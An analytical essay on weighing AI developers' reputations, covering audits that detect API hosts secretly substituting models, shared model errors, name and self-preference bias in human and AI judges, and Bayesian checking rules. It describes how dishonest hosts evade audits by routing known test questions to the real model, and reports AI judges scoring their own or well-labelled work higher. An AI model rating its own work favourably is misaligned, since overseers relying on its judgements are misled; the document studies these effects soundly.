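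Cai and colleagues found that models are hard to audit from the text of their answers alone. They trained programs to distinguish the answers of four open models from those of compressed versions, and the programs were right about half the time, no better than chance. An earlier study had used the same method to tell unrelated models apart with about 98% accuracy. Scores on standard tests were almost as unhelpful. Alibaba's Qwen2-72B scored 82.2% on a test of general knowledge, and its compressed version scored 82.0%.

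A customer loses little from a substitution that lowers a score by 0.2 points, but the loss may be larger on other tasks. Zhang and colleagues compared the official GPT-4o mini with Qwen2.5-7B, the model that one reseller's version of GPT-4o mini resembled. The two models scored 44.6% and 42.9% on graduate-level science questions, but 14.4% and 3.3% on competition mathematics. An auditor who tested only science could easily have missed the substitution.

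Dishonest hosts can also try to avoid detection by recognising well-known test questions and sending only those to the real model, or by substituting only some of the answers. In one of Cai and colleagues' experiments, a statistical test could detect a compressed 70-billion-parameter model when the model wrote all the answers, but did no better than chance when it wrote a fifth of them.

Honest hosts running the same model can still give different answers because their software and hardware differ. Cai and colleagues set two open models to choose the most probable next token every time, which should remove all randomness. But across 100 prompts, the hosts' answers never exactly matched those from the researchers' own computers, so an auditor who required identical text would accuse every host, including honest ones.

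Mei, Tian and colleagues (2026), in *API-TAIL*, from the company TokenRhythm Technologies, propose an audit that allows for honest differences in hosts' settings. The auditor needs a copy of the advertised model to calculate how surprising each of the host's answers would be if that model had written it. Hosts often choose different temperatures, the setting that controls how randomly a model picks its words, and a higher temperature makes all the answers somewhat more surprising. The auditor therefore finds the temperature that best fits the whole batch and counts the answers that are still more than three standard deviations too surprising. A substitute model tends to leave more of these. In one version of the test, the auditor flags a host with more than seven such answers in 200, because an honest host rarely produces so many.

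On 26 endpoints that Mei and colleagues classed as honest, the audit raised false alarms at most 6.9% of the time. They then simulated hosts that sent 10% of requests to a substitute model. With 200 requests, the audit caught the substitution at least 69% of the time in 13 of 16 settings. It did worst when the substitute was the previous release of the same model. In one such setting, it caught the substitution at most 7% of the time, even when the older release wrote a quarter of the answers. Each audit cost less than 16 cents in API charges and took a few minutes of computing. The method can't check GPT, Claude or Gemini, because outsiders don't have copies of those models.

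Even a fairly good audit can flag more honest hosts than dishonest ones. Suppose that one host in 20 substitutes models, and that an audit catches 70% of these and wrongly flags 5% of the honest ones. Of 1,000 hosts, it would flag 35 dishonest and about 48 honest ones. A flagged host therefore has a 42% chance of being dishonest, which is reason to test it again. A host that passes has a 1.6% chance, down from 5%, which is mildly reassuring.

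Cai and colleagues consider two stronger checks. The first uses log-probabilities, the numbers that the one-letter test uses to detect updates. These change noticeably even when a host compresses a model, but many hosts do not reveal them. The second uses chips that run a model in a sealed area and certify which software and weights are inside. In a trial with 64 simultaneous requests, this reduced the text produced per second by less than 3%. However, the host has to agree to use the chips, and the customer has to trust the chips' manufacturer instead of the host.

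### Different models with the same mistakes

Models from different companies, served by honest hosts, can still fail on the same questions. Kim and colleagues measured how often two models gave the same wrong answer when both were wrong. On HELM's four-option questions, the average pair matched 60% of the time, compared with a third if they had chosen randomly among the wrong options. Among 349 open models on Hugging Face's leaderboard, where most questions have ten options, the average was 42%, compared with 12.7% by chance.

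Having the same developer made little difference to how often two models gave the same wrong answer when both were wrong. It raised this match rate by 2.2 percentage points on HELM and 6.6 on Hugging Face, where a shared architecture added another 7.6. Accuracy mattered more on HELM. Kim and colleagues estimate that two models of average accuracy from the same company would match on about 62% of their joint errors, while two models from different companies would match on about 74% if each were one standard deviation more accurate than average. A buyer who consults the best models from two famous companies may therefore get less independent opinions than one who consults two mediocre models from the same company, although the better models will still be right more often.

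Models may share mistakes because they learned from much the same public text. Some wrong options are also more tempting than others, as Kim and colleagues acknowledge, and better models may prefer the ones closest to the truth. Errors in the answer key would also make models appear to share mistakes, since two good models would both give the true answer and be marked wrong. The 60% figure probably overstates how much models share real misunderstandings, but tempting wrong answers probably occur outside exams too. For example, several assistants could well make the same mistake about a receipt for a laptop that its owner uses half for work.

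Kim and colleagues also simulated hiring. Twenty models rated 60 CVs against job descriptions, and each simulated firm interviewed the quarter of applicants that its model rated highest. If 20 firms chose at random, only 0.3% of applicants would get no interview. When the firms used different language models, about 20% got none. Some of those people were presumably unsuitable for the job, so shared mistakes probably don't explain the whole difference. Still, an applicant whom one model underrates can't count on another company's model to rate them higher.

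These models are from 2025 or earlier, and most of the evidence comes from multiple-choice questions. If accuracy itself makes models more alike, today's models may share even more of their remaining mistakes, but the older data isn't enough to conclude that.

### What agreement is worth

Suppose that each of the bookkeeper's receipts belongs in one of four tax categories, and that he has two assistants that are each right 80% of the time. When they agree, the chance that they are right depends on how often they go wrong together:

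P(right, given that they agree) = *R* / (*R* + *B* × *s*)

Here *R* is the share of receipts that both get right, *B* is the share that both get wrong, and *s* is how often they choose the same wrong category when both are wrong.

If their mistakes are independent, both are wrong on 4% of receipts (0.2 × 0.2) and pick the same wrong category on a third of those. Suppose instead that both are wrong on 12%, an invented figure, and pick the same wrong category on 60% of those, the average on HELM. The last column of the table is for two brands that run the same model and always give the same answer.

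| Out of 100 receipts | Independent mistakes | Partly shared mistakes | Same model, two brands |
|---|---|---|---|
| Both right | 64 | 72 | 80 |
| One right, one wrong | 32 | 16 | 0 |
| Both wrong, different categories | 2.7 | 4.8 | 0 |
| Both wrong, same category | 1.3 | 7.2 | 20 |
| Chance that an agreed answer is right | 98% | 91% | 80% |
| Bookkeeper's time if he checks only disagreements | 48 minutes | 93 minutes | 200 minutes |

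If each check takes one minute and each missed mistake loses him ten, as before, checking all 100 receipts himself would take 100 minutes. If the two assistants make mistakes independently, the second one halves his work. If they share some of their mistakes, it saves him seven minutes, and he may spend that long sending the receipts to both. If the two brands run the same model, he gains nothing from the second one and feels safer than he should.

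Disagreement is informative even when the assistants share many mistakes. In the middle column they disagree on about 21 receipts, and the first assistant is wrong on 13 of them (62%), compared with 9% of the receipts where they agree. The bookkeeper would do well to check every disagreement and some of the agreed answers.

Kim and colleagues used AI models to grade other models and found that these judges overrated less accurate models, because a judge accepts wrong answers that it would have given itself. The effect was larger for some models from the judge's own company.

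### When a second brand is a second opinion

A second brand's product provides an independent check to the extent that it makes different mistakes from the first. If both products run the same model with the same instructions, the second adds almost nothing. They may still occasionally disagree, as two runs of one model do, so a disagreement doesn't prove that the models are different.

A second product with the same model can still help if it has better information. An app that looks up this year's tax rules may correct a mistake that the model makes from memory, but it will help less if the model has misread the receipt. A different model from another developer is usually a better check, but a different developer does not guarantee much independence. With the bookkeeper's numbers, raising the match rate by the 2.2 or 6.6 points associated with a shared developer lowers the value of agreement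 by less than one percentage point. Two models from one company may share more mistakes than this suggests, since Kim and colleagues' estimate covers only the questions that both get wrong.

The bookkeeper can measure the overlap with the 100 receipts he keeps for testing updates by counting those that both assistants put in the same wrong category. If each assistant is right about 80% of the time, a count of one or two would suggest that their mistakes are nearly independent, and a count of seven would mean that their agreement is about as informative as in the middle column. A count close to 20 would suggest that he is paying two companies for the same model. The count will vary somewhat by chance, and it applies only to receipts.

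If he finds a large overlap, he can replace the second assistant with a different kind of check, such as the tax authority's published guidance or a colleague who has not seen the assistants' answers. He needs this check most when both assistants agree on a receipt and a mistake would be expensive.

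## How much weight people and AI judges give the name

The weight a developer's name deserves depends on the task, the version and the host, so people could easily give it too much or too little. Researchers can measure the weight people give it by showing them output of the same quality under different names. The name is not a valid cue to quality within such an experiment, so any difference in how people respond comes from their beliefs about the source.

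### The same feedback, two descriptions

In *User Judgment of an AI Model is Biased by its Description*, Chu, Karcz and colleagues (2025) ran an experiment of this kind on practice job interviews. Each student answered 13 interview questions over video. Trained researchers scored the answers from 0 to 100 for conciseness and for signs of anxiety, and chose advice from a prepared list. A few days later the students saw the scores and advice, which they believed had come from an AI model.

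Half of the 42 students read that a graduate student had built the model from a decision tree, a simple chain of yes-or-no questions, and trained it on 150 interview transcripts. The other half read that Meta AI had built it as a deep neural network and trained it on 63 million news articles and more than 100 interview transcripts. Everyone had to pass a short quiz on the description before going on.

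The table shows the probability that a random student from the Meta group would respond more favourably than a random student from the other group, calculated from the paper's test statistics. If the description made no difference, the figure would be 50%.

| Measure | Meta group more favourable | *p* |
|---|---|---|
| Student's own rating moved towards the system's | 76% | 0.004 |
| Student's rating was close to the system's | 74% | 0.007 |
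| Agreed with the written advice | 69% | 0.031 |
| Willing to apply the advice | 68% | 0.044 |
| Willing to use the system in future | 66% | 0.061 |
| Trusted the system | 60% | 0.269 |

With six tests, one or two could look significant by chance. After a standard correction, only the first two remain significant, and both measure what students did with the system's scores rather than what they said about it. The difference in trust is in the same direction, and 42 students are too few to rule out a real effect. Chu and colleagues suggest that a description may affect reliance without affecting trust. If they are right, surveys that ask only about trust will miss some of a name's influence.

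The experiment can't show how much of the effect is due to the name "Meta". The two descriptions differed in the developer, the algorithm, and the source and size of the training data, and each explicitly labeled the model "Basic" or "Advanced". To isolate the developer's effect, the researchers would have had to credit the same decision tree to Meta in one group and to the graduate student in the other. Chu and colleagues warn that large companies may have an unfair advantage over small ones. That is plausible, but their data are equally consistent with students ignoring the company and being impressed by the neural network.

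The experiment also does not show that the Meta group was wrong. Someone who knows only the two descriptions has good reason to expect more from the neural network. The feedback was decent, since the people who produced it agreed with one another about 82% of the time. The students who gave it little weight may therefore have made the bigger mistake. The students came from computer science courses, and a bookkeeper who has never heard of a decision tree might not react to the description, or might react only to the famous name.

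### What people say they use a name for

For *Humans, AI, and Context*, Kim, Watkins and colleagues (2023) interviewed 20 regular users of Merlin, a free app that identifies birds from photographs and sound recordings. They sorted the answers by a standard theory that divides trustworthiness into ability, integrity and benevolence.

Users judged the app's ability mostly from their own experience. Most thought it was right nine or ten times out of ten, which is close to the figure of about 90% for good photographs that one of its developers gave in 2016. They judged its integrity by the developer's reputation. Fourteen of the 20 knew that the Cornell Lab of Ornithology, a respected centre for bird research, had made the app. None of them knew how the app worked, but they trusted the lab's authority and expertise. They judged the app's benevolence by the good reputation of the birdwatching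 community.

This seems a sensible way to use a developer's name. A birdwatcher can check whether a bird is a warbler but can't inspect how the lab trained its model or what it does with location data, and a long public record is some evidence about both. This use of the name also suggests that confidence in a company's intentions doesn't always spill over into confidence in its model's ability, as Liao and Sundar worry it will.

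Users trusted the app in general but didn't accept every answer. They were more sceptical when it reported a species that is rare in the area, or one of the small brown birds that even experts confuse. Some compared their recording with the app's reference recordings or asked more experienced birdwatchers, and a few ignored any identification they couldn't confirm. When asked whether they would recommend Merlin to a vet who couldn't identify a sick bird, one user doubted that the developers had trained it on sick birds, and the lab's reputation doesn't help answer that question.

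Users who knew little about birds were less able to judge the app's accuracy. One said that the app had seemed perfect, but that a beginner wouldn't notice its mistakes. Another inferred that it was accurate from its large number of users. So the people who most needed an outside cue had to rely on popularity, which Schlicker and colleagues consider one of the less relevant cues. The study is small, covers only people who liked the app enough to keep using it, and relies on their own accounts of why they trusted it.

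Professional programmers also report giving an AI tool's name limited weight. In *Plausible Is Not Enough*, a 2026 survey of 239 code reviewers, 32.3% said that the AI tool's reputation shaped their initial trust. When asked about changes written by people, 77.9% chose the author's track record and 59.6% the author's experience. The gap between 32.3% and 77.9% is large, but the researchers did not test it because the two options appeared in different questions.

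One reason may be that a colleague's track record is more specific than a tool's reputation. The colleague's record usually comes from the same project and the same sort of work, and the colleague will still be there to explain the code later. A tool's reputation is an average over thousands of other people's projects. Fewer reviewers also considered the responsible person's knowledge of that part of the software when AI had written the change. 72.5% considered it for human authors, and 44.1% for the person who had prompted the AI. More reviewers considered the size of the change when AI had written it (57.7%) than when a person had (45.0%).

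Reviewers rely more on their own reading by the time they approve a change. For AI-written changes, 55.2% said they were most often satisfied by reasoning through the critical cases themselves, compared with 28.5% for human-written ones. Only 15.0% would trust an AI's output because the tests passed, while 52.6% would trust a human author's reasoning. If reviewers do what they say, even a badly misplaced reputation would have limited effect on the code they approve.

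People's reports of how much a source matters to them appear to be a rough guide to how much it affects them. In the survey, 64.9% of respondents reported less initial trust in AI-written changes than in human ones. But it also cites an experiment by Singh and colleagues in which 385 developers decided whether to accept a code revision labelled as a person's work or an AI's, and the label had no statistically supported effect on their decisions. Chu and colleagues found the opposite mismatch, with a clear effect on behaviour and an uncertain one on stated trust.

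### Names and AI judges

Companies and researchers often use one AI model to score other models' answers, because human graders are slow and expensive. If the judge can see which model wrote each answer, that model's reputation may influence the score, and readers will then mistake the score for independent evidence about the model.

Saraf, Rezvani Boroujeni and colleagues (2025), in *Quantifying Label-Induced Bias in Large Language Model Self- and Cross-Evaluations*, tested this with ChatGPT-4o, Gemini 2.5 Flash and Claude Sonnet 4. Each model wrote a short blog post for each of ten titles, and all three judged all 30 posts. The posts appeared without names, with the true names, or with the names swapped in two ways. The table shows how often each judge picked its own post as the best for a title. A judge with no preference would do so a third of the time.

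| Judge, choosing its own posts | No names | True name | False name |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini | 45.3% | 11.3% | 51.4% as "Claude" |
| Claude | 46.7% | 60.0% | 54.2% as "ChatGPT", 18.5% as "Gemini" |
| ChatGPT | 50.0% | 44.7% | 25.8% as "Gemini" |

Gemini chose its own posts about a tenth of the time when they carried its own name and half the time when the same posts carried Claude's. In general, the name "Claude" raised a post's chances of being chosen and "Gemini" lowered them. Saraf and colleagues report that changing the name shifted these votes by up to 50 percentage points, but shifted results by no more than 12 points when the judges rated each post's coherence, informativeness and conciseness separately.

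The two figures are compatible. Suppose three equally good posts get ratings that vary at random with a standard deviation of five points, and the name on one of them adds five points to its rating. That post would get the highest rating about 63% of the time instead of 33%. A modest bias in ratings can therefore decide most close comparisons, and the best models from leading companies are often close in quality.

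The name carried some information, because the other two judges picked Gemini's posts only 7% to 12% of the time even when no names were shown. Once the names appeared, Claude never chose Gemini's posts and ChatGPT chose them 1.3% of the time. But a judge that can read the post already has most of the evidence, so the name should add very little. The study used only ten titles, with one post per model for each, which is too few to show how large the effect would be elsewhere.

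A more basic objection, raised by Chae, Kim and colleagues (2026) in *Self- and Other-Labels Induce Bidirectional Bias in LLM Judges*, is that when judges see real model names, the votes don't show whether a preference comes from a model's reputation or from the judge favouring itself. The researchers tested whether judges favour themselves without naming any model. Ten models each repeatedly picked 20 story ingredients from a list of 200 ready-made sentences, so that no judge could recognise its own writing style. The models then scored the selections on a seven-point scale. Some selections were labelled "your own selection" and others "another language model", and half of these labels were false.

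The label "your own" raised the average score by 0.43 points, whether or not it was true. All ten judges scored selections higher with it than with the other label. In a second test with research proposals, it raised the overall score by about 0.2 on a ten-point scale but lowered the feasibility score. So a judge can favour work labelled as its own, even when reputation isn't involved.

Gemini may have preferred posts marked "Claude" to posts marked "Gemini" because it misidentified itself as Claude, in which case the preference could be a form of self-preference. *Extreme Self-Preference in Language Models* (2025) reports that when researchers asked Gemini whether it was Claude, it typically answered that it was, and that Anthropic had trained it. ChatGPT-4o showed similar confusion. In that study, a model's self-preference tended to follow the identity it had been given, true or false.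 Nobody has shown that this happened in the blog-post experiment, where the judges had a different task, but the possibility means that even the best evidence for a reputation effect may have another explanation.

Chae and colleagues also say that the blog posts' style and quality could have influenced the results. This worries me less, because each post was the same under every name. A judge model from a fourth company would settle the main question. If researchers first checked that it knew which company had made it, then had it read the posts under true and false names, any preference among the three names would have to come from something it associates with them.

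Newer judges may react less to names. In *The Judge Is Not Impartial* (2026), eight models ranked answers to 200 medical questions, first without the writers' names and then with them. Seeing the names slightly reduced the judges' tendency to favour their own answers, but after correction for multiple tests, only the reduction for a Claude Opus model was statistically clear. Among the judges with available scores, GPT-5.6 Sol had by far the strongest self-preference, at 2.98 without names and 2.90 with them, so hiding the names would hardly have helped. This comparison measures only whether judges favour themselves, not whether they all favour one famous company.

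AI judges may also mark down unknown names. Chae and colleagues cite a 2025 study by Marioriyad and colleagues in which AI judges preferred work labelled as an expert's, then a human's, then a language model's, and put work of unknown origin last. A bookkeeper may be similarly tempted to count an unknown name against a company. A bookkeeper who consults a ranking made by AI judges can check whether the judges saw the names. If they did, a famous company's high score may partly reflect its reputation.

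### How first-hand errors change the first impression

Experience should eventually correct a mistaken belief about a developer, and the experiments by Jones and colleagues give some idea of how quickly. In the first, 123 students discussed four questions with an AI assistant and saw the correct answer after each conversation. The researchers then measured how far the assistant could sway them on a fifth question.

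After four conversations, an assistant that had been right every time moved students' confidence about 14 points further towards its position than one that had been right twice. The difference between being right twice and never was smaller and could have been due to chance. The track record seems to have worked as a simple cue, since it made about as much difference when the assistant only stated an answer as when it argued for one. The track record affected confidence only when students saw the correct answers.

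People's initial trust can also depend on whether the advice comes from an AI or a person. In the fourth experiment, students followed AI advisers 83% of the time and human advisers 65%, and a good record helped the AI advisers more than the human ones. The code reviewers, however, reported trusting AI less than people. The students were solving physics puzzles with nothing to lose, while the reviewers would have to answer for a software failure, so neither result shows how much people in general trust AI at first.

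Knowledge of the subject affects how much people learn from an AI system's errors. Chu and colleagues cite a study by Nourani and colleagues in which people identified insects and similar animals with an AI system that made its mistakes either early or late. Only those who knew the subject formed a first impression that affected their later trust. The others presumably couldn't recognize the mistakes, like the Merlin users who knew little about birds.

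A trusted name can also slow people's learning about how reliable an assistant is, because they check less of what they trust. Suppose the bookkeeper uses a famous assistant and an unknown one, and each gets 20% of receipts wrong. He checks one in 20 of the famous assistant's receipts and half of the unknown one's.

| After 100 receipts from each | Famous assistant | Unknown assistant |
|---|---|---|
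| Actual mistakes | 20 | 20 |
| Receipts he checked | 5 | 50 |
| Mistakes he found, on average | 1 | 10 |
| Mistakes per receipt checked | 20% | 20% |

If he remembers only how many mistakes he found, the unknown assistant looks ten times worse, which appears to confirm the reputation he started with. He can avoid this by counting mistakes per receipt checked, though five checks are too few for a reliable rate. Checking the same number of randomly chosen receipts from each assistant would be better.

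None of these experiments varied the developer's name and the number of errors together, so they can't show how many mistakes it takes to cancel the effect of a good name. The students in the interview experiment never learned of any errors by the system, and Chu and colleagues leave open whether a worse system would have reduced the effect of the description. A direct test would give two groups the same assistant with the same planned mistakes, tell one group that a famous developer made it and the other that an invented developer did, and record how often people followed its advice after each mistake. If the groups' reliance converged after three or four mistakes, a misleading reputation would matter mainly at the start of use, but it would matter much more if the gap lasted for fifty.

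### Use and validity in the same sample

Showing that people overweight a developer's name requires measuring both the weight they give it and the weight it deserves, for the same models and task. A search of recent preprints found no study that does this, and none that compares the weight people give to errors they see first-hand with the weight they give to the developer's name. Either kind of study may exist elsewhere.

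*Human-AI Interaction* (2026) comes fairly close to measuring how much weight people give the name. Twenty-four students who had taken a course on digital circuits compared answers from ChatGPT, Gemini and Claude, two at a time, and another AI system also assessed the answers. The students always knew which model had written each answer, because the researchers wanted to capture the influence of brand recognition. But if the students preferred ChatGPT's answers, they could have been responding to the name or to the answers themselves. A second group that judged the same answers without names would have let the researchers tell the two apart.

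Suppose researchers gave 20 receipt-sorting assistants to two groups of bookkeepers, showed only one group the makers' names, and asked everyone to predict each assistant's accuracy after seeing a few of its answers. The researchers then tested all 20 on receipts with known categories. In this invented example, the group without names expected the famous companies' assistants to be three points more accurate than the others, and the group with names expected a lead of 15 points, so the names added 12 points to the expected lead. If the true lead was five points, the names should have added only two, and the bookkeepers gave them six times as much weight as they should have. But if the true lead was 20 points, the names should have added 17, and the bookkeepers gave them too little weight.

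The existing evidence can't show whether people give developers' names more weight than they deserve. Zou's survey measured trust, while the accuracy figures come from tests that its respondents never saw, so the 54% trust ranking and the 15% variance share aren't on the same scale. For ordinary goods, De Langhe and colleagues measured both the weight people gave user ratings and the weight the ratings deserved, and found that people gave them too much. People may well give AI developers' names too much weight too, especially when they can't check the answers, but the studies so far show only that descriptions and names can change people's and models' judgements of identical or equally good work.

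## Using reputation as a starting estimate

A user can estimate how much weight a developer's name deserves for his own task without waiting for better studies. One way is to start by treating the name as the results of a few imaginary tests, then add real results as he tests the system. The real results eventually outnumber the imaginary ones.

### How many tests a name is worth

Statisticians call a belief held before seeing new evidence a prior, and they often describe a prior about accuracy with a beta distribution. This is a curve from 0 to 100% that is higher at the accuracies the person thinks more likely. Two numbers set its shape, and the bookkeeper can think of them as counts of right and wrong answers. Nine right and one wrong give an average of 90% and an 87% chance that the true accuracy is above 80%. Ninety right and ten wrong give the same average but a much narrower curve,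 because a hundred tests leave less doubt than ten. To update the belief, he adds the right answers he observes to the first count and the mistakes to the second.

To turn a reputation into counts he needs two estimates. The first is *m*, the accuracy he expects from the developer's models. The other is *s*, the standard deviation of that accuracy across the developer's models and tasks. The variance of a beta distribution with *n* imaginary tests is *m*(1 − *m*)/(*n* + 1), so the name is worth

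*n* = *m*(1 − *m*)/*s*² − 1

tests. For a developer whose models average 90%:

| Spread across models and tasks (*s*) | Tests the name is worth (*n*) |
|---|---|
| 0.03 | 99 |
| 0.06 | 24 |
| 0.09 | 10 |
| 0.15 | 3 |
| 0.30 | 0 |

A buyer can easily underestimate *s* by considering only the differences between a developer's models. Suppose these differ by 0.09 on a typical task, and a model's accuracy varies by a further 0.12 from one task to another. If the two kinds of variation are unrelated, *s* is the square root of the sum of their squares, or 0.15. The developer's name is then worth three tests, instead of the ten it would be worth if *s* were 0.09. Measured scores also suggest a low weight. The scores of the four Claude models on Artificial Analysis's index have a standard deviation of about 12 points, and if a developer's accuracy on receipts varied that much, its name would be worth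 about five tests.

The method can go wrong in two ways. A single smooth curve doesn't fit a developer that releases mostly excellent models and an occasional terrible one, so *n* will understate how bad the terrible models are. Also, if a developer's good reputation rests on a benchmark score, adding that score again as a new test counts the same evidence twice.

### Adding test results

In this invented example, the bookkeeper tries two assistants. He expects 90% accuracy from the known developer's assistant and 50% from the unknown developer's, and counts each expectation as ten tests. The first assistant therefore starts with nine right answers and one wrong, and the second with five of each. Both then do equally well on his receipts.

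| | Known developer | Unknown developer |
|---|---|---|
| Before any tests | 0.90 | 0.50 |
| After 13 of 20 right | 0.73 | 0.60 |
| After 65 of 100 right | 0.67 | 0.64 |

After 20 receipts, the known developer has 22 right out of 30 and the unknown one has 18 out of 30. The gap between them has shrunk from 40 points to 13, and after 100 receipts it is about four. Since both starting estimates have the same weight and the test results are the same, the gap is the original 40 points multiplied by 10/(10 + the number of real tests). It takes 70 real tests to reduce it to five points.

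The 50% is hard to defend, because the bookkeeper has no evidence that the unknown developer's assistant is wrong half the time. A better starting estimate would be the average accuracy of assistants by little-known developers, with a large spread because he knows little about any one of them. If that average were 0.80 and the spread 0.20, the starting estimate would count as much as three tests. After 13 of 20 right, the estimate for the unknown developer's assistant would be 0.67, six points below the known developer's instead of 13.

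### When to stop checking

The bookkeeper needs the estimate mainly to decide whether to check the assistant's work. An unchecked answer costs him, on average, the chance that it is wrong multiplied by the cost of an error. A checked answer costs him the check. He should therefore rely on the assistant without checking only if

accuracy > 1 − (cost of checking / cost of an error).

Suppose a check now takes two minutes, because he has to find the original invoice, and a missed mistake still loses him ten. The bar is then 1 − 2/10, or 0.80. The known developer's assistant passes on its name alone, with an estimated accuracy of 0.90. After the 20 tests it fails, because the estimate drops to 0.73 when the name is combined with the test result of 0.65. There is still about a one-in-five chance that its true accuracy is above the bar, so he may want to run more tests before deciding.

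Checking the first 20 receipts takes little time and could prevent a much larger loss. If he trusted the developer's reputation and the true accuracy were 65%, a thousand receipts would contain 350 mistakes, which would take him 3,500 minutes to fix, compared with 2,000 minutes to check every receipt. If the true accuracy were 90%, as the reputation suggested, checking the first 20 would take 40 minutes and save him about 20 minutes of repairs, a net loss of 20 minutes.

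The starting estimate affects how many right answers an assistant needs. To raise the estimate above 0.80 with 20 tests, the known developer's assistant needs 16 right answers. The unknown developer's assistant needs all 20 if its estimate starts at 0.50, or 17 if it starts at 0.80 with a weight of three.

| True accuracy | Known developer passes | Unknown developer passes, starting at 0.50 | Unknown developer passes, starting at 0.80 |
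|---|---|---|---|
| 90% | 96% | 12% | 87% |
| 65% | 12% | 0.02% | 4% |

With the harsh starting estimate, he would, seven times in eight, wrongly hold back an assistant that is 90% reliable. This matters less if he keeps testing, since such an assistant would typically reach the threshold after a little over 30 tests, or about an hour of checking, but it matters a great deal if the unfamiliar name stops him from trying the product at all.

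The rule assumes that a check always finds the mistake. If he notices only half of the mistakes he looks at, checking saves him half as much, and the threshold drops to 0.60. People who are bad at spotting errors therefore gain little by looking for them, and need a better way of checking or a different way of doing the task.

Once he stops checking he also stops learning, so he should go on checking a few receipts picked at random.

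### Discounting old results after an update

After an update, old test results still count, but as fewer tests. Suppose the old version sorted 65 of 100 receipts correctly. Its estimated accuracy is 0.65, with a standard deviation of about 0.047. If updates typically move accuracy on a task by about 0.09 in either direction, the standard deviation for the new version is the square root of 0.047² + 0.09², or about 0.10. Putting this and *m* = 0.65 into the formula gives about 20 tests, so the bookkeeper counts the old record as 13 right and 7 wrong.

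Now suppose the new version gets 19 of 20 receipts right. The known developer's name is still worth its ten tests.

| Treatment of the 100 old results | Estimate for the new version |
|---|---|
| Count them in full | 0.72 |
| Count them as 20 tests | 0.82 |
| Ignore them | 0.93 |

If he gave the old results full weight, he would keep checking an assistant that has probably improved. If he ignored them, he would be relying on 20 receipts and a developer's reputation that had already misled him once. With the old results discounted, the new version just meets his standard. A longer record would hardly help, because even 10,000 tests of the old version would count as only 27 after an update of this size.

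When nobody has announced an update, he can scale the expected movement by the chance that one happened. At the average rate of suspected changes in the 2025 monitoring of APIs, that chance is 35% after six months, so 100 old tests would count as about 44 new ones. Many of the suspected changes probably had no effect on accuracy, so 44 is more likely too low than too high. The 0.09 is also a guess until he has tested the same receipts across a few updates and seen how much the results change.

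### Users who can't run tests

People do check AI answers, despite the objection that hardly anybody will. *When Should I Trust This?* (Warren, Eser and colleagues, 2026) surveyed 1,000 American adults who use an AI chatbot at least once a month. Of these, 947 said they sometimes verified its answers, 14 said they always did, and 39 said they never did. They mostly looked things up online, read the sources the chatbot supplied, or looked at what other people had written on the subject. Asking several chatbots the same question was one of the least common methods, and it is a weaker check when the products share a model. These are self-reports from May 2025, and people may well overstate how often they check.

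Many users therefore already do some of the work, but they don't keep a tally. They would need to choose answers at random and write down how many they checked and how many were wrong. Choosing at random is the harder habit. In the survey, 38.9% said that important subjects prompted them to double-check. On a five-point scale of agreement with the statement that they check only what seems obviously false, the average was 3.12. Suppose ten of the bookkeeper's 100 receipts look odd, and the assistant gets five of these wrong, along with nine of the 90 that look normal. The assistant is right 86% of the time, but if he checks only the odd ones, he'll find it right half the time and conclude that he must check everything.

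Some users can't tell a right answer from a wrong one, however they choose the sample. The bookkeeper can use last year's receipts, which an accountant has already sorted, but someone with a question about a rare illness has no such answers to check against. She has to rely on other people's tests instead of the developer's name, if anyone has run them. The same formula gives the weight of those tests. Suppose a model scores 80% on a benchmark of 1,000 questions, and such scores typically differ by ten points from the model's accuracy on a user's own task. The benchmark is then worth about 15 of her own tests. It would still be worth about 15 with a million questions, because the uncertainty comes from the difference between the tasks.

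Organisations can also spread the work of testing across their members. If an association of 500 bookkeepers ran 100 receipts through an assistant and spent two minutes checking each, the checking would average less than half a minute per member. The members' receipts are presumably much more like one another than like a general benchmark.

### Rare and severe failures

The other objection is stronger. Twenty tests will seldom reveal a rare mistake, and some rare mistakes are terrible.

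The checking rule at least shows how much such mistakes matter. Suppose that 99 mistakes in 100 still take up ten minutes of the bookkeeper's time each, but the hundredth takes up 10,000 minutes because the assistant has emailed a client's bank details to a thief. The average mistake now takes up about 110 minutes, and the bar rises from 0.80 to 0.98. The known developer's assistant would need about 45 right answers in a row to reach it. If every mistake took up 10,000 minutes, the bar would be 0.9998 and the assistant would need almost 5,000 right answers in a row.

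The bookkeeper won't run 5,000 tests to decide whether to stop checking receipts, so for severe failures he should limit what the assistant can do instead of trying to estimate the failure rate. It can draft emails for him to send and work on file copies that don't contain bank details.

People who can't limit the damage in this way can rely only on reputation and specialists' tests, such as measurements of how often planted instructions succeed. They then rely mostly on reputation in the cases where fear of losing customers does least to keep a company careful, so their prior should have a wide spread.

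### Confidence labels and sources

Even an accurate estimate of an assistant's reliability is the same for all its answers, whereas a label beside each answer could help the bookkeeper choose which ones to check. Suppose an assistant sorts 80 of 100 receipts correctly. It marks 60 of them "high confidence" and gets 57 of those right, but it gets only 23 of the other 40 right. If he checks only the 40, checking takes 80 minutes and repairing the three mistakes he missed takes 30, for a total of 110. Checking everything would take 200 minutes, as would checking nothing and repairing all 20 mistakes. The labels would save him no time if the assistant were right 80% of the time in both groups.

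Warren and colleagues tested how such labels affect people. They showed 5,151 American adults a screenshot of a chatbot answering a question about caring for a snake plant, the acceleration of a block, or the dose of a blood-pressure drug. Some people saw a right answer and others a wrong one. The wrong answer about the drug gave a starting dose five times too high. The screenshot also included a confidence label, a percentage, icons for sources, sources with cautious or confident wording, or none of these.

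People rated the accuracy of right answers at 3.78 on a five-point scale and of wrong ones at 3.63, so they could barely tell them apart. Answers marked as high confidence averaged 3.77 and those marked as low confidence 3.62, so the labels affected ratings about as little as correctness did. Once the researchers revealed whether the answer was right, the kind of indicator made no clear difference to trust, and correctness accounted for nearly half of the variation.

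In the experiment, a wrong answer was as likely to carry a "high confidence" label as a right one, so the labels contained no information and people were better off ignoring them. The result therefore isn't good evidence that labels are useless in general. Real labels might be informative, and people might learn that by using them, but each participant saw only one exchange. At the time of the study, four of the six researchers worked at Meta, which has its own chatbot.

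Among people who saw a confidence indicator, learning that an answer was wrong lowered trust by 1.42 points, and learning that it was right raised it by 0.45. Warren and colleagues connect the sharper losses after confident mistakes with earlier findings that people quickly abandon an algorithm once they see it err. But it is reasonable for anyone who started with a good opinion to lose somewhat more trust after a wrong answer than they gain after a right one. If the bookkeeper's name-based estimate is 0.90, one right answer raises it to 0.91 and one wrong answer lowers it to 0.82. Giving up on the assistant after a single mistake, as one interviewee said they probably would after a confident one, is a much stronger reaction.

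Users also disagree about what a confidence percentage means. Of the eight Warren and colleagues interviewed, some took it as the chance that the answer was right, others as the share of the answer that was right or that came from the cited source. One thought that high confidence meant the system had already checked its answer, which would be a reason not to check it again. The bookkeeper can find out what "85%" means in practice by collecting the receipts with that score and counting how many are right.

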